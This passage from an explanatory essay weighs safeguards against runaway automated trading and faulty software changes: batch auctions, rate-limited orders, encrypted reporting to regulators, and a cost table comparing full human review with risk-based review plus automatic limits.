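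One proposal is for exchanges to collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction in which everyone trades at the same price. Being a microsecond faster would then rarely matter, so firms would compete on price and could run a five-millisecond check on each order without falling behind their rivals. This would remove one of the main commercial arguments against pre-trade controls.

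Holding auctions every tenth of a second would not bring back human oversight, because people cannot react that quickly. Knight's 45 minutes of wrong orders would have spanned 27,000 auctions. An exchange would need to hold auctions minutes apart to let people check orders between them, and investors would then wait much longer to trade.

If only one exchange holds auctions, it may also lose traders to rivals where they can trade at once. Fast traders usually cushion sudden price movements, so a rule that drove them away could make markets more fragile, though Budish and colleagues expected their design to attract more buyers and sellers. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds for years before switching to continuous trading in 2020, but its decision doesn't show whether auctions make errors less damaging.

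Frazier describes a different proposal by Albert Kyle, one of the economists who studied the 2010 crash. Traders would state how many shares they want and the maximum speed at which to buy them, and the exchange would fill the order gradually. If someone ordered 46,800 shares over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, the exchange would buy two shares a second. A person who spotted a mistake after ten minutes could cancel the order after buying only 1,200 shares. Slow selling protected Citigroup in this way in 2022. But a program that wrongly sends a thousand slow orders still trades quickly in total, so firms would also need a limit on the total.

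Andrew Lo of MIT has proposed a safeguard against crashes in which every program works as intended, Frazier reports. Large institutions would send encrypted information about their activities to a regulator, who could then see that 50 firms were about to sell the same thing without learning which firms they were. Tyler Cowen, an economist at the Mercatus Center, argues that more AI will make markets safer, because firms will use a greater variety of models and be less likely to sell at the same time. His argument depends on competition, because variety could fall even as the use of AI grows if most firms buy the same few models.

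### Human approval or automatic limits

A company that makes 5,000 software changes a day and spends three minutes reviewing each one needs 250 hours of review a day, or about 31 full-time reviewers. If only the riskiest 2 percent need human approval, people review 100 changes a day, which takes five hours.

To see what the company loses, suppose that ten of the 5,000 changes are faulty, that four of those are among the riskiest 100, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of the faulty changes they see. The last column assumes that they catch 95 percent if they spend 15 minutes on each change:

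| | Everything, 3 minutes each | Riskiest 2%, 3 minutes each | Riskiest 2%, 15 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes reviewed per day | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Hours of review | 250 | 5 | 25 |
| Faulty changes caught | 8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Faulty changes missed | 2 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

Switching to the second column saves 245 hours of review a day and lets through 4.8 more faulty changes, or about 51 hours saved per additional fault. If an hour of review costs $100, the switch pays off when the average missed fault costs less than about $5,100. It probably pays off for a photo-sharing app, but it may not for an order router, where one fault could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

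Reviewing only the riskiest changes has two drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Reviewers who also read routine changes learn how the system normally behaves, which helps them in an emergency. The method for choosing the riskiest changes will also miss some dangerous ones. CrowdStrike's data file and Google's quota policy might both have looked routine. The company could have people review a random 1 percent of the other changes, which would take about two and a half hours a day. At the rates above, they would catch a fault the method had missed only about once every 21 days, but after a year or two the company would have some idea of how well the method works.

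Automatic limits could make up for the reduced review. To match the results of reviewing everything, they would have to stop about 71 percent of the 6.8 faulty changes that get past the reviewers in the second column. This seems achievable for faults with obvious effects, such as crashes or runaway orders, but much harder when a program produces wrong results without any obvious sign of failure. Slow human review is most worth the time for faults of this second kind.

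The case for automatic limits is strong when errors are fast and have measurable effects, because a person can't enforce a limit that a program will exceed in less than a second. People are more useful for choosing the limits beforehand and deciding when it is safe to restart. RTS 6, for example, requires the system to disable a repeating program and a designated employee to turn it back on. To send an order that its controls have blocked, a firm must have its risk staff verify the exception and a designated person authorise it.

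Restarting a halted program needs as much care as stopping it. In 2013, a Goldman employee lifted the automatic blocks alone, which a rule requiring a second person's approval would have prevented. But such a rule may keep a working program stopped for a few minutes after a false alarm.
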